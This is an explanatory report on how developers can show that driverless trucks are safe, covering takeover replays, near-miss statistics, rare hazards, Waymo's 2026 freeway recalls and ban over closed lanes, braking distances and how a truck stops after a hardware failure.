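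Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which implies at least 29,000 takeovers, or an average of at least one every 210 miles. Very few takeovers had anything to do with safety, so a raw count of them is a poor measure of danger.

The cars also had 18 real contacts. In 14 of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Of the 29 simulated contacts, 23 were angled collisions or sideswipes. The simulated contacts also included five of the eight most severe events, those in which an airbag went off or would have. The real contacts alone would have given a misleading picture of the crashes these cars would have without a safety driver.

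*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this combination of supervised driving and replay as a simulated deployment. Waymo uses it to estimate how often its cars would have crashed without safety drivers and compares that rate with human benchmarks.

### Where judgement enters

The result of a replay can depend on how the other driver is assumed to react. Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph starts to change lanes 40 feet ahead of a car doing 75 mph, and the safety driver steers back. In the replay, the truck completes the lane change. If the car's driver is assumed to react in 1.5 seconds and brake moderately, at 10 feet per second squared, the car slows to the truck's speed with about 7 feet to spare. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and the same braking, the car hits the trailer at a relative speed of about 8 mph. The takeover therefore counts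 as a critical intervention only if the slower reaction is assumed, even though the truck behaves identically in both replays.

Waymo's published results used a driver model that gives one response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledged that real drivers vary and that better models might change some outcomes. A developer can instead repeat each replay with a range of plausible reactions and report how often contact occurs.

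Adding up the collision probabilities for all takeovers gives a better estimate than counting the takeovers above a threshold, provided that the probabilities are realistic. Suppose a fleet has 20 takeovers, each with a 30% chance that a collision would have followed. None is a critical intervention, because a collision was never the more likely outcome, but without the safety drivers there would have been about six collisions.

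If a safety driver brakes eight seconds before reaching a stalled car, engineers have to guess whether the software would have noticed it in time. They can replay the scene in simulation, but the longer the replay has to run, the more its result depends on how realistic the simulation is. A later takeover shows more of what the software would have done, but it exposes people to more danger. A developer could also tell safety drivers to wait longer, which would lower its takeover rate without improving the software.

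Engineers must also choose which version of the software to replay. Schwall and colleagues used the version that was driving at the time, because Waymo had used those same takeovers to improve later versions. Replaying the takeovers with newer software can show that a fix works on the recorded events, but it does not fairly estimate how the new version would handle unfamiliar ones.

### When the safety driver stops paying attention

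If the safety driver misses an error and nobody is hurt, there is no takeover to replay. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mcity (2019), the University of Michigan's automated-vehicle research centre, calls this the first fatal crash involving a prototype designed to drive without human supervision. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

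In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Carnegie Mellon University safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018) argued that a lone safety driver's attention should be expected to lapse, and that blaming the driver misses the lesson. A developer has to show that its safety drivers stay alert, have time to respond and can take control. The drivers also need to know well how the system normally behaves, or they will not recognise an error in time.

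Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, the viewers began to miss more of the jumps. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people who had other tasks to do at the same time caught far fewer automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

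Better software can make supervised testing more dangerous for a while if the safety driver grows complacent. In an invented example, the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one error in 1,000, so an error goes uncorrected every million miles. Engineers then reduce the errors to one every 20,000 miles, but the driver becomes complacent and misses one in 20. An error now goes uncorrected every 400,000 miles, which makes the supervised truck two and a half times as dangerous even though its software is 20 times better.

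Complacency also distorts the evidence, because the takeover rate falls both when the software improves and when safety drivers miss more errors. A developer can partly distinguish better software from less attentive drivers by searching the logs for errors that nobody corrected. Kodiak says its software triage team analyses every test run event by event, which could reveal some of these errors.

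### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and engineers can find them in the logs whether or not the safety driver reacted. To do so, they use surrogate measures, which are quantities that stand in for crash risk. One is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A truck at 65 mph that is 88 feet behind a car at 45 mph has a time to collision of 3 seconds. If both vehicles are travelling at 65 mph, the gap is not closing and the time to collision is infinite, even if the truck is only 10 feet behind.

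Hard braking is another surrogate, though it misses cases where the truck fails to react. Companies also combine several measures into one score. Kodiak announced that its trucks had tied for the highest score among more than 1,000 commercial fleets on a benchmark from Nauto, a fleet-safety company. The score summarises driving events and behaviours, but its formula is proprietary and it does not estimate the crash rate.

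Researchers once tried to estimate crash rates by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio, but *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that it is hard to ensure the ratio stays stable. It credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with developing an alternative in 2006 based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the most extreme observations to estimate the chance of even more extreme ones.

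An analyst first records the lowest time to collision in each encounter and keeps those below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. Let y be how far an encounter falls below the threshold, so that y = 1.5 means a collision. If the threshold is strict enough, the chance that a near miss goes at least as far as y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as severity increases. The shape ξ describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down among the most severe near misses. The analyst estimates both from the near misses, sets y to 1.5 to get the chance of a crash per near miss, and multiplies by the number of near misses to get the expected number of crashes.

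In an invented example, a truck has 100 near misses in a million miles, and σ is 0.25 seconds. The predicted crash rate is extremely sensitive to ξ:

| Shape ξ | Share of near misses that end in a crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01% | 95 million |
| 0 | 0.25% | 4 million |
| 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.1 million |

When ξ is exactly zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is below about −0.17, the formula gives a crash probability of zero. With only 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so we cannot reliably tell which row applies, and the estimated crash probability could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

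Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the approach at five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of morning traffic at each intersection five times, using a conventional rule-based model and then a machine-learning model trained on real driving. They extrapolated from the simulated near misses to a yearly crash rate and compared it with police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. The machine-learning model's near misses gave predictions in line with the crash record, but those from the rule-based model did not give meaningful predictions. Counting the crashes simulated by the machine-learning model also gave poor results.

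This is encouraging, but a few years of crash data from one intersection provide only a rough test of a prediction. If an intersection had six crashes in three years, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 0.7 to 4.4 a year. A prediction could be wrong by a factor of two and still fall inside that interval.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) shows the direction of error more clearly. It applied an extreme value model to data from Waymo's sensors and compared the predicted and observed numbers of near misses at times to collision from 0.9 down to 0.2 seconds. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones, and some observed counts fell outside its 95% intervals. Overpredicting severe near misses might make a developer too cautious about crashes, but the comparison did not include actual collisions.

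Both studies covered city traffic, and neither tested whether the method can predict crashes by a driverless truck on an interstate. A more basic problem is that the extrapolation works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. A truck that usually brakes a little late will have many close calls for each collision. But a truck that fails to recognise overturned trailers may drive for years without a related near miss and then hit one at 65 mph without braking. Adding more late-braking events to the data would not reveal that flaw.

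Even when such a flaw causes a near miss, the log contains no time to collision for a person the software never registered. Engineers would have to find the person by running different software on the raw sensor data or by having people review the footage.

### The heavy tail of surprises

Fixing every error found in testing may not be enough if most dangerous situations have yet to appear. Koopman illustrated this with two imaginary vehicles that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles and are each driven a billion miles in testing.

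Suppose two vehicles are each tested for 1 billion miles. The first is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. Engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Its test produces about 1,000 surprises, almost all different, so engineers see only about 1% of the kinds. Even if they fix every one they see, the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

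The second vehicle faces what statisticians call a heavy tail, in which each hazard is very rare but together the hazards make up much of the risk. Real traffic presumably contains both common and extremely rare surprises, in unknown proportions. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and a colleague argued that a heavy tail might make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if all the evidence on known ones looked good. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) similarly pointed out that software fixed until it passes a set of tests is free of the errors those tests can find, but may still fail in a slightly different situation.

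Developers can reply that a good fix covers more than one surprise. Training the software on people lying in the road should help with many postures and kinds of clothing, and a truck can slow down for an object it cannot identify. Aurora, for example, did not train its system to detect aircraft, but expects its truck to track a helicopter landing on the highway as a generic object and drive around it. If many fixes work this broadly, the tail is less of a problem than Koopman's second example suggests.

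Koopman is sceptical in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, arguing that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things, such as a stop sign on a pole held by a construction worker. Machine-learning software also tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so it may not slow down or ask for help when it should. He adds that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. The disagreement is about how well the software generalises, which a developer can partly test with surprises that its engineers have not used for training.

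### Estimating what has not appeared yet

ISO 21448, an international standard that Aurora draws on, calls for developers to make the chance of encountering an unknown hazardous scenario sufficiently small. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of such scenarios, but suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

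The Good-Turing estimate of the rate at which new kinds of event are still appearing is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. If 5 kinds have each appeared exactly once in 1 million miles, new kinds are still appearing at a rate of about 5 per million miles.

To see why, suppose one kind of event occurs at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing it exactly once in m miles is λm × e^(−λm). The chance of not seeing it at all is e^(−λm), so the rate at which it will now appear for the first time is λ × e^(−λm). The chance of seeing it exactly once is therefore m times this rate. This is true whatever λ is, so it is also true when we add up each quantity across all kinds of event.

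A developer could use the estimate to tell Koopman's two vehicles apart. After a billion miles, the first would probably have no kinds of surprise seen exactly once, while the second would have about 990, which means new kinds would still be appearing about once every 1.01 million miles. If the number of kinds seen only once keeps growing in proportion to mileage, the developer has good reason to think it faces a heavy tail.

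Small counts make the estimate rough. With 5 one-off events in a million miles, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 12 per million miles. With no one-off events, the estimate is zero, but the upper bound is 3/m, the same as in the zero-crash rule.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. A mattress, a ladder and a burst tyre in the lane may count as three one-off events if engineers record them separately, but they count as one kind seen three times if all are recorded as debris. Engineers should therefore fix their categories before looking at the results. They should also count only the kinds that matter for safety, since most new things on a highway are harmless. Because the estimate assumes that driving conditions stay the same, a figure for Dallas to Houston does not apply to a new route.

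### What truck developers publish

Kodiak said in September 2026 that its trucks had been completing deliveries between its hub in Lancaster, just south of Dallas, and Houston, including the surface streets at each end, without the safety driver taking control. It had begun daily preparation runs in August with the hardware and software it planned to use for driverless operation. The statement as reported does not give the number of such deliveries, the share of runs that had a takeover, or how many takeovers were critical.

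Without those figures, the statement could be true even if takeovers were quite frequent. If a safety driver had to take over once every 500 miles on average, about 65% of the 219-mile runs would still have no takeover.

Kodiak, then called Kodiak Robotics, made a similar announcement. FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics hits milestone in driverless trucking* reported deliveries without a takeover on a 205-mile stretch of the same interstate, including more than 800 miles in one day. The company's head of policy said that the system handled everything on the highway "a good percentage of the time". Runs without a takeover were possible well before Kodiak considered removing the driver. By the rule of three, 800 miles without a takeover would put the 95% upper bound on the takeover rate at one every 267 miles.

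Kodiak also publishes an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the share of claims and evidence in its safety case that it considers materially complete. The measure rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak: Driverless Long-Haul Truck Launch on Track for 2026* (2026). It tracks progress on the safety case rather than how safe the truck is, and the remaining 7% could include the hardest claims.

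In a company statement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Aurora reported more than 250,000 driverless miles by January with no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver. That wording excludes any collision that Aurora attributes to someone else, and the figure does not cover interventions during supervised testing.

California publishes more about the vehicles tested there, through annual reports of test mileage and takeovers that covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). These reports do not cover tests between Dallas and Houston, and takeover counts are hard to compare across companies because their routes and instructions to safety drivers differ. A truck developer could give outsiders much better evidence by publishing its miles and critical interventions for each software release, along with the rules it used to classify the interventions.

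### What a clean record supports

Suppose a developer drove 3.5 million supervised miles on one route with one software release and had no critical interventions. The upper bound on its rate of critical interventions would be about 0.86 per million miles, below the human rate of 1.34 police-reported crashes per million miles for combination trucks. That would be fairly good evidence that the truck could handle ordinary driving on that route without crashing unusually often. The comparison is rough, because a simulated contact is not the same as a police-reported crash, and it depends on safety drivers being attentive and replays being realistic.

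Such a record would justify further steps towards launch but not, by itself, removing the safety driver. The same upper bound is about 87 times the interstate benchmark for fatal crashes. A developer could argue that few critical interventions prevented a death, but it would need evidence about how fast and severe the collisions would have been. It would also need other evidence about hazards that never arose during the test and errors that neither the safety driver nor anyone reviewing the logs noticed.

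## Are freeways easier than city streets?

Freeways are easier than city streets in that they have fewer hazards per mile. Developers therefore have less reason to worry about hazards that never came up in testing, which is much of the appeal of starting on freeways. But freeway crashes do more harm, and the scarcity of hazards can make it harder to prove that a vehicle is safe there.

### Why truck developers start there

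Interstates remove most situations in which road users get in each other's way. A median separates opposing traffic and ramps replace crossings, so nobody turns left across a truck's path and there are no signals to read. Pedestrians are rare. On a city grid, a truck might pass ten intersections in a mile and have to predict what several people will do at each one. On an interstate between towns, it may pass one interchange in several miles.

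The difference between freeways and city streets is greater for trucks than for cars. A trailer is 8.5 feet wide, which leaves 21 inches on each side in a standard 12-foot interstate lane and 9 inches in a 10-foot city lane. At a street corner, the trailer's rear wheels cut inside the path of the tractor's front wheels, so the driver has to swing wide and may need to enter another lane.

A truck can also run between the same two terminals for years while its developer maps the road and learns every difficult merge, whereas a robotaxi goes wherever its passengers ask. Aurora and Kodiak both chose the interstate between Dallas and Houston for their highway service.

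Waymo worked in the opposite order, and covered tens of millions of driverless miles on surface streets before it opened freeways to the public.

Official death rates give some support to the truck developers. *Fatality Rates by Functional Class (2007)* is old, but it allows a direct comparison:

| Road type, all traffic, 2007 | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| Urban interstates and other freeways | 0.58 |
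| Urban collector streets | 0.82 |
| Urban arterial streets | 0.99 |
| Urban local streets | 1.32 |
| All urban streets except freeways | 1.04 |
| Rural interstates | 1.04 |

The death rate on urban freeways was just over half that on city streets. But long-haul trucks spend much of their time on rural interstates, where the rate was the same as on city streets. FHWA's *Fatality Rate per 100 Million Annual VMT* shows a similar pattern for 2008, with 0.48 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles on urban interstates, 1.01 on rural interstates and 0.97 on the main city streets.

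Freeways have probably become safer relative to city streets since then. According to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities*, the death rate on all rural roads fell from 2.12 in 2008 to 1.56 in 2024, while the national rate fell only from 1.26 to 1.19. Urban roads must therefore have become deadlier per mile, and busy streets may account for much of the increase. However, NHTSA estimated that in 2024 deaths rose by 3% on rural interstates and fell by 5% or 6% on urban interstates and urban streets.

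Large trucks have less than half as many fatal crashes per mile on interstates as on other roads, but those other roads include rural highways and lanes, where the 2007 death rates for all traffic ranged from 2.23 to 3.18. The comparison therefore shows that interstates are much safer than country roads, but not that they are safer than city streets.

All these rates also describe human drivers, who have trouble with different things than software does. Software doesn't get bored on eight hours of empty road, as people do, so it could improve on the human record most where fatigue causes the crashes. But if it misreads a row of traffic cones, human death rates won't reveal the problem, because few human drivers make that mistake.

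### What speed changes

A vehicle at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed. An error that dents a door on a city street can therefore kill someone on a freeway. This is partly why rural interstates had the same death rate per mile, despite having so few of a city's hazards.

Speed also makes hazards harder to see in time. To have eight seconds' warning, a vehicle has to recognise an object from about 290 feet away at 25 mph and from about 760 feet at 65 mph. At the longer distance, the object covers about a seventh as much of a camera image and returns about a seventh as many lidar points. The software therefore has less information for identifying a dropped ladder or a strip of tyre tread. A loaded truck needs more warning than a car because it takes longer to stop.

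Stopped vehicles are also dangerous because freeway traffic mostly moves at similar speeds, so drivers and planning software tend to treat the vehicle ahead as something to follow. A stalled car in the lane looks much like a moving one until the gap starts to close, and by then a truck at 65 mph has little time to react.

Bad weather can expose errors that matter only at high speed. One of Waymo's cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its fleet in May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on higher-speed roads the car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Better detection alone would not have fixed this, since the software could detect the water and still drive on.

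Help is also further away. The midpoint of Kodiak's 219-mile route is about 110 miles from either end, nearly two hours' drive for a crew unless the company stations people along the way. A driverless car that can't handle a situation on a city street can often stop where it is and do little more than block traffic, but a vehicle that stops in a freeway lane becomes a hazard, and work zones often close the shoulder.

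### Why fewer hazards can mean slower proof

Engineers need to see a truck meet a hazard many times before they can say how well the truck handles it. If closed lanes are one-tenth as common per mile on freeways as on city streets, a truck has to drive ten times as far on freeways to meet the same number. That takes only about four times as many hours, because a truck at 65 mph covers 2.6 times as much road in an hour as one at 25 mph.

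To put numbers on it, let h be the number of closed lanes per mile and p the chance that the truck mishandles one. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that p is below some limit takes 3/p closed lanes without a mistake, which means driving

3/(p × h) miles

Suppose the limit is one mistake per 1,000 closed lanes, and the truck has to pass 3,000 closed lanes without a mistake to show that it meets this limit. That would take 300,000 miles on city streets with a closed lane every 100 miles, and 3 million miles on a freeway with one every 1,000 miles.

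A good reply to this argument is that if closed lanes are ten times rarer, the truck can mishandle ten times as large a share of them without making more mistakes per mile. The developer would then only have to show that p is below 1 in 100, which takes 300 closed lanes and therefore the same 300,000 miles. If only the number of mistakes per mile matters, the rarity of closed lanes doesn't change how many test miles the developer needs.

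I don't think the reply shows that freeways are easier, though, because a mistake there is more likely to kill someone. If a mistake on a freeway does five times the harm, the developer has to show a mistake rate one-fifth as high, which takes five times as many miles. The people in the work zone are also entitled to more protection than a good average safety record provides.

A truck that drives into 1 in 100 closed lanes would be an unreasonable danger to road workers, even if it rarely encounters closed lanes. Engineers can also only fix the software faults they find, and they seldom find them on roads where hazards are rare.

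A developer can reduce the problem by seeking out hazards. For example, it can send supervised trucks through every work zone in the region or set up lane closures on a test track. But it then has to know which hazards to test, and show that they resemble the ones its trucks will meet.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A year later it offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By then its cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes and construction zones:

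| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | Drove between cones in the Bay Area | 7 |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes | 8 |
| 9 November | Entered lanes closed off with cones | 3 |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned about and responded to closures. The Bay Area entries followed within a month. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger's post describing a car that "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police.

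The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again. On 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all the ones that could drive on freeways without a human. Since Waymo owns the cars, the recall mainly meant sending them new software.

Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It did not say how many cars each problem affected. A closed lane is often the emptiest part of the road, so a planner that penalises driving near traffic much more than crossing a line of cones could choose the closed lane even after detecting every cone.

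Waymo updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June. It said the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The update also gave remote assistance staff more scope to help a car that had entered a zone. According to Waymo's filing, the company began returning to freeways on 25 June, but *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

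The entries in October and November came after this fix. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

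Waymo also changed its approved operating scope on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed for construction, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, but said it would continue testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel. Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that they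 can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

Waymo filed a second freeway recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a remedy and that its cars remained off freeways.

Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the recent construction-zone encounters on US 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It later said the same of all 11 closed-lane entries since the start of October. This may mean that the cars usually slowed down or found a clear path, but 11 entries are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 11 entries.

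The company also says that, overall, its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Both can be true even if the cars remain dangerous to road workers, because road workers are a tiny share of the people a robotaxi passes.

Koopman, the safety engineer, was more critical of how Waymo responded. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, without waiting for more incidents a week later. He counted the freeway problem as the third, after flooded roads and stopped school buses, for which Waymo had tried a quick fix, seen more incidents and then issued a recall. The autumn entries strengthen his case, because they followed a full recall and then a further restriction.

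They also show how hard it is to prove that a fix works when the hazard is rare. The fix may have worked at every work zone in the spring and still failed in the autumn at ones laid out differently. Without knowing how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, outsiders can't tell whether the failure rate fell after June.

### What carries over to trucks

Waymo's record doesn't measure how often Aurora's or Kodiak's trucks would make the same mistake, because their software and sensors are different. A truck can carry its sensors higher than a car, which may help it detect cones beyond the traffic ahead. But newer hardware did not eliminate the problem at Waymo, whose June recall covered its fifth-generation system and whose November recall covered the sixth generation as well. With any sensors, the planning software also has to weigh a line of cones against a hazard in the open lane.

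The pattern of the failures may apply to trucks better than their rate does. At least 15 of the 24 entries happened on three days, when several cars running similar software met similar closures. Similarly, if the software misreads a work zone on a busy freight route, every truck that passes may drive into it until somebody notices and stops the fleet.

This clustering also weakens the evidence from repeated routes. A fleet might make 2,000 trips along one highway, passing three work zones each time and never entering a closed lane. If those 6,000 passes were independent tests, the upper bound on the fleet's failure rate would be 1 in 2,000. But if the road crews used only 20 different layouts in that time, and each layout either always or never causes the software to fail, the fleet has passed only 20 independent tests. The upper bound on the share of new layouts that would cause a failure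 is then about 14%.

Fixed routes do give truck developers a practical advantage. A company with one highway to watch can check planned closures every day, send a supervised truck through a new work zone first, and cancel driverless trips if the layout looks difficult. Waymo had to track closures across whole metropolitan areas. Its attempts to keep cars away from closed lanes failed in both April and November, so a truck developer should still plan for closures missing from its list.

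Emergency scenes are harder to plan for because they arise without warning. A truck may reach a crash minutes after it happens, when an officer is waving traffic across the median and no cones are out yet. Waymo's other November recall, for manual traffic control at intersections, followed a collision on 8 May. A car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for that recall on 6 November. A truck likewise needs to keep following an officer's instruction when its view of the officer is blocked, and to recognise a patrol car weaving across the lanes as an order to stay back.

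A mistake that frightened Waymo's passengers could kill a road crew if a truck made it. A loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 16 times as much as a robotaxi, and it can't turn sharply out of a coned lane or easily reverse out of one.

Truck developers have published little that shows how well their systems handle highway work zones. Aurora includes work zones in its operating domain, day and night, but the domain only defines where the company lets its trucks drive. Kodiak's claims about deliveries without a takeover cover whole trips, so they don't separate a trip through a difficult lane closure from one on an open road. More useful figures would be the number of different work-zone layouts the trucks have met, how many were missing from the company's list of closures, and how often a truck would have entered a closed lane if the safety driver hadn't taken over.

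## What happens when something fails at highway speed?

The Waymo cars that drove into closed lanes made driving errors while their hardware was working. Hardware can also fail, as when a tyre bursts, an air line leaks or a computer freezes. A human driver who notices can usually get the truck to the side of the road. In a driverless truck, the automated driving system has to do this with whatever equipment still works.

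An 80,000-pound truck at 65 mph has about 15 megajoules of kinetic energy, roughly 85 times as much as a two-tonne car at 30 mph. To stop, the truck has to shed that energy, mostly as heat in its brakes.

### How far ahead the truck has to see

A truck covers some distance before its brakes act and more while they slow it. If it travels at speed v, reacts in time t and then slows at a steady rate a, it stops in

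vt + v²/(2a)

The federal braking standard, FMVSS 121, provides a basis for estimating a truck's deceleration, a. NHTSA's 2009 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, requires most new tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet when loaded. The old limit was 355 feet, and NHTSA expected the change to save about 227 lives a year once every tractor met it. Stopping in 250 feet takes an average deceleration of 15.5 feet per second squared, a little under half the acceleration of gravity. At the same deceleration, a truck needs 293 feet to stop from 65 mph.

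The standard also has a test for a tractor with a single leak or break in its main braking system. It allows that tractor up to 720 feet to stop from 60 mph, which means slowing only about a third as hard as a tractor with intact brakes must.

The table applies these limits at 65 mph. The wet-road deceleration is an assumption, and so are the reaction times of 0.5 seconds for software and 1.5 seconds for an alert person.

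| At 65 mph | Deceleration (ft/s²) | Braking distance | Total, 0.5 s reaction | Total, 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 15.5 | 293 ft | 341 ft | 436 ft |
| Wet road | 10 | 454 ft | 502 ft | 597 ft |
| Dry road, one brake fault | 5.4 | 845 ft | 893 ft | 988 ft |

NHTSA cautions that the loaded test does not directly reflect how a complete rig stops on the road, because the tractor pulls a trailer with no working brakes on a surface with good grip. A real truck may stop better or worse than the test result.

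To avoid a stationary object by braking alone, the truck has to recognise it from at least its total stopping distance. If the software needs another second of observation to confirm that the object is real, that adds 95 feet. On a wet road, the truck then has to first detect the object from about 600 feet away.

Braking slightly late greatly increases the speed of impact, because a truck loses most of its speed in the last part of the stop. On a dry road, a truck that recognises a stalled car from 250 feet away, 91 feet too late to stop, hits it at about 36 mph.

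A truck has to slow down when its sensors cannot detect objects far enough ahead. If spray cuts that distance to 300 feet, the truck can travel at no more than about 50 mph and still stop in time on the wet road in the table. A brake fault also lowers the safe speed. Eight seconds' warning at 65 mph, or about 760 feet, is more than enough for a truck with working brakes but too little for one that needs 893 feet to stop. A truck that detects a brake fault should therefore slow down immediately, even if the road ahead is clear.

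### From the first symptom to a stop

When something fails on a truck at 65 mph, the truck still needs enough working equipment to see, steer and brake until it has stopped, a property engineers call fail-operational. It can't safely cut its own power when it detects a fault, as a factory robot often can, because it would keep rolling with nothing steering it.

Suppose the main computer freezes on an open interstate. It normally sends a backup computer a message every 0.02 seconds, and the backup treats five missing messages in a row as a failure. The backup takes control 0.1 seconds later, when the truck has gone 19 feet since the freeze. It spends eight seconds moving the truck onto the shoulder, then brakes gently, at 5 feet per second squared. The truck stops about 27 seconds and a third of a mile after the freeze, and the backup has to work for that whole distance.

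A component that keeps sending plausible but wrong data is harder to detect than a frozen computer, whose messages stop. If a knock turns a lidar by one degree, an object 500 feet away appears almost 9 feet to one side, so a stalled car could appear to be in the wrong lane. The truck can compare the lidar with a camera, but if the two disagree, it may need a third sensor or a known landmark to work out which one is wrong.

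Steering faults leave the least time for diagnosis. If a false command pushes the truck sideways at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, the trailer covers the 21 inches to the lane line in about three-quarters of a second. The truck keeps drifting while it corrects, so if it can push back only as hard as the fault pushed it, the correction has to begin within about half a second to keep it in its lane.

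What the truck should do next depends on what it has lost:

| What fails | What may still work | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| One brake circuit | The other circuit, with a much longer stopping distance | Slow down at once and leave the road |
| Steering motor | A second motor, if the truck has one | Steer to the shoulder, or brake in the lane if no steering remains |
| Main power supply | A separate battery, for a limited time | Stop well before the battery runs down |
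| Main computer | A backup computer, perhaps with simpler software | Follow a stopping path prepared before the fault |
| One sensor | Other sensors that cover part of the same view | Slow to suit the remaining range, and stop if the gap is serious |
| One tyre | The neighbouring tyre where wheels are paired, but nothing at the front | Hold the lane, slow gently and pull over |

A large air leak can stop the truck wherever it is, because air brakes contain strong springs that apply the brakes when air pressure drops too low. In other failures, the system has to choose between driving on to an exit, stopping on the shoulder and stopping in its lane. Driving on avoids a roadside stop but may mean relying on equipment that no longer has a backup. The shoulder is usually better than the lane, unless it is too narrow or someone is already standing on it.

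Financial Express reports that Texas rules require an autonomous vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if a system failure prevents it from driving. "Minimal" means the lowest risk achievable at the time, which can still be high. A truck parked at a rest area and a truck stopped in a live lane in fog could both qualify, so a developer's count of successful stops is of little use unless the developer also reports where the trucks stopped.

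The truck also has to avoid stopping too easily. An engineer can make fault detection more sensitive by declaring a failure after two missing messages instead of five, but a brief glitch will then make a working truck pull onto the shoulder.

### Beacons in place of triangles

Traffic can hit a truck that has stopped safely, so federal rules require the driver to switch on the hazard lights and set out reflective triangles or flares within ten minutes. At least one must be about 100 feet behind the truck, or up to 500 feet away if a curve or hill hides the truck. A truck with an empty cab has nobody to do this.

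In 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked for permission to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead. FMCSA examined the two studies the companies had submitted and refused the request in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024).

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first study for Waymo, with 48 drivers on a test track. In daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected a truck parked after a curve when it was marked with beacons, compared with all 12 in the group that saw triangles. FMCSA considered the beacons significantly worse in that condition, but the groups were too small to establish that. If the two devices were equally good, all three misses would fall in the beacon group about 11% of the time.

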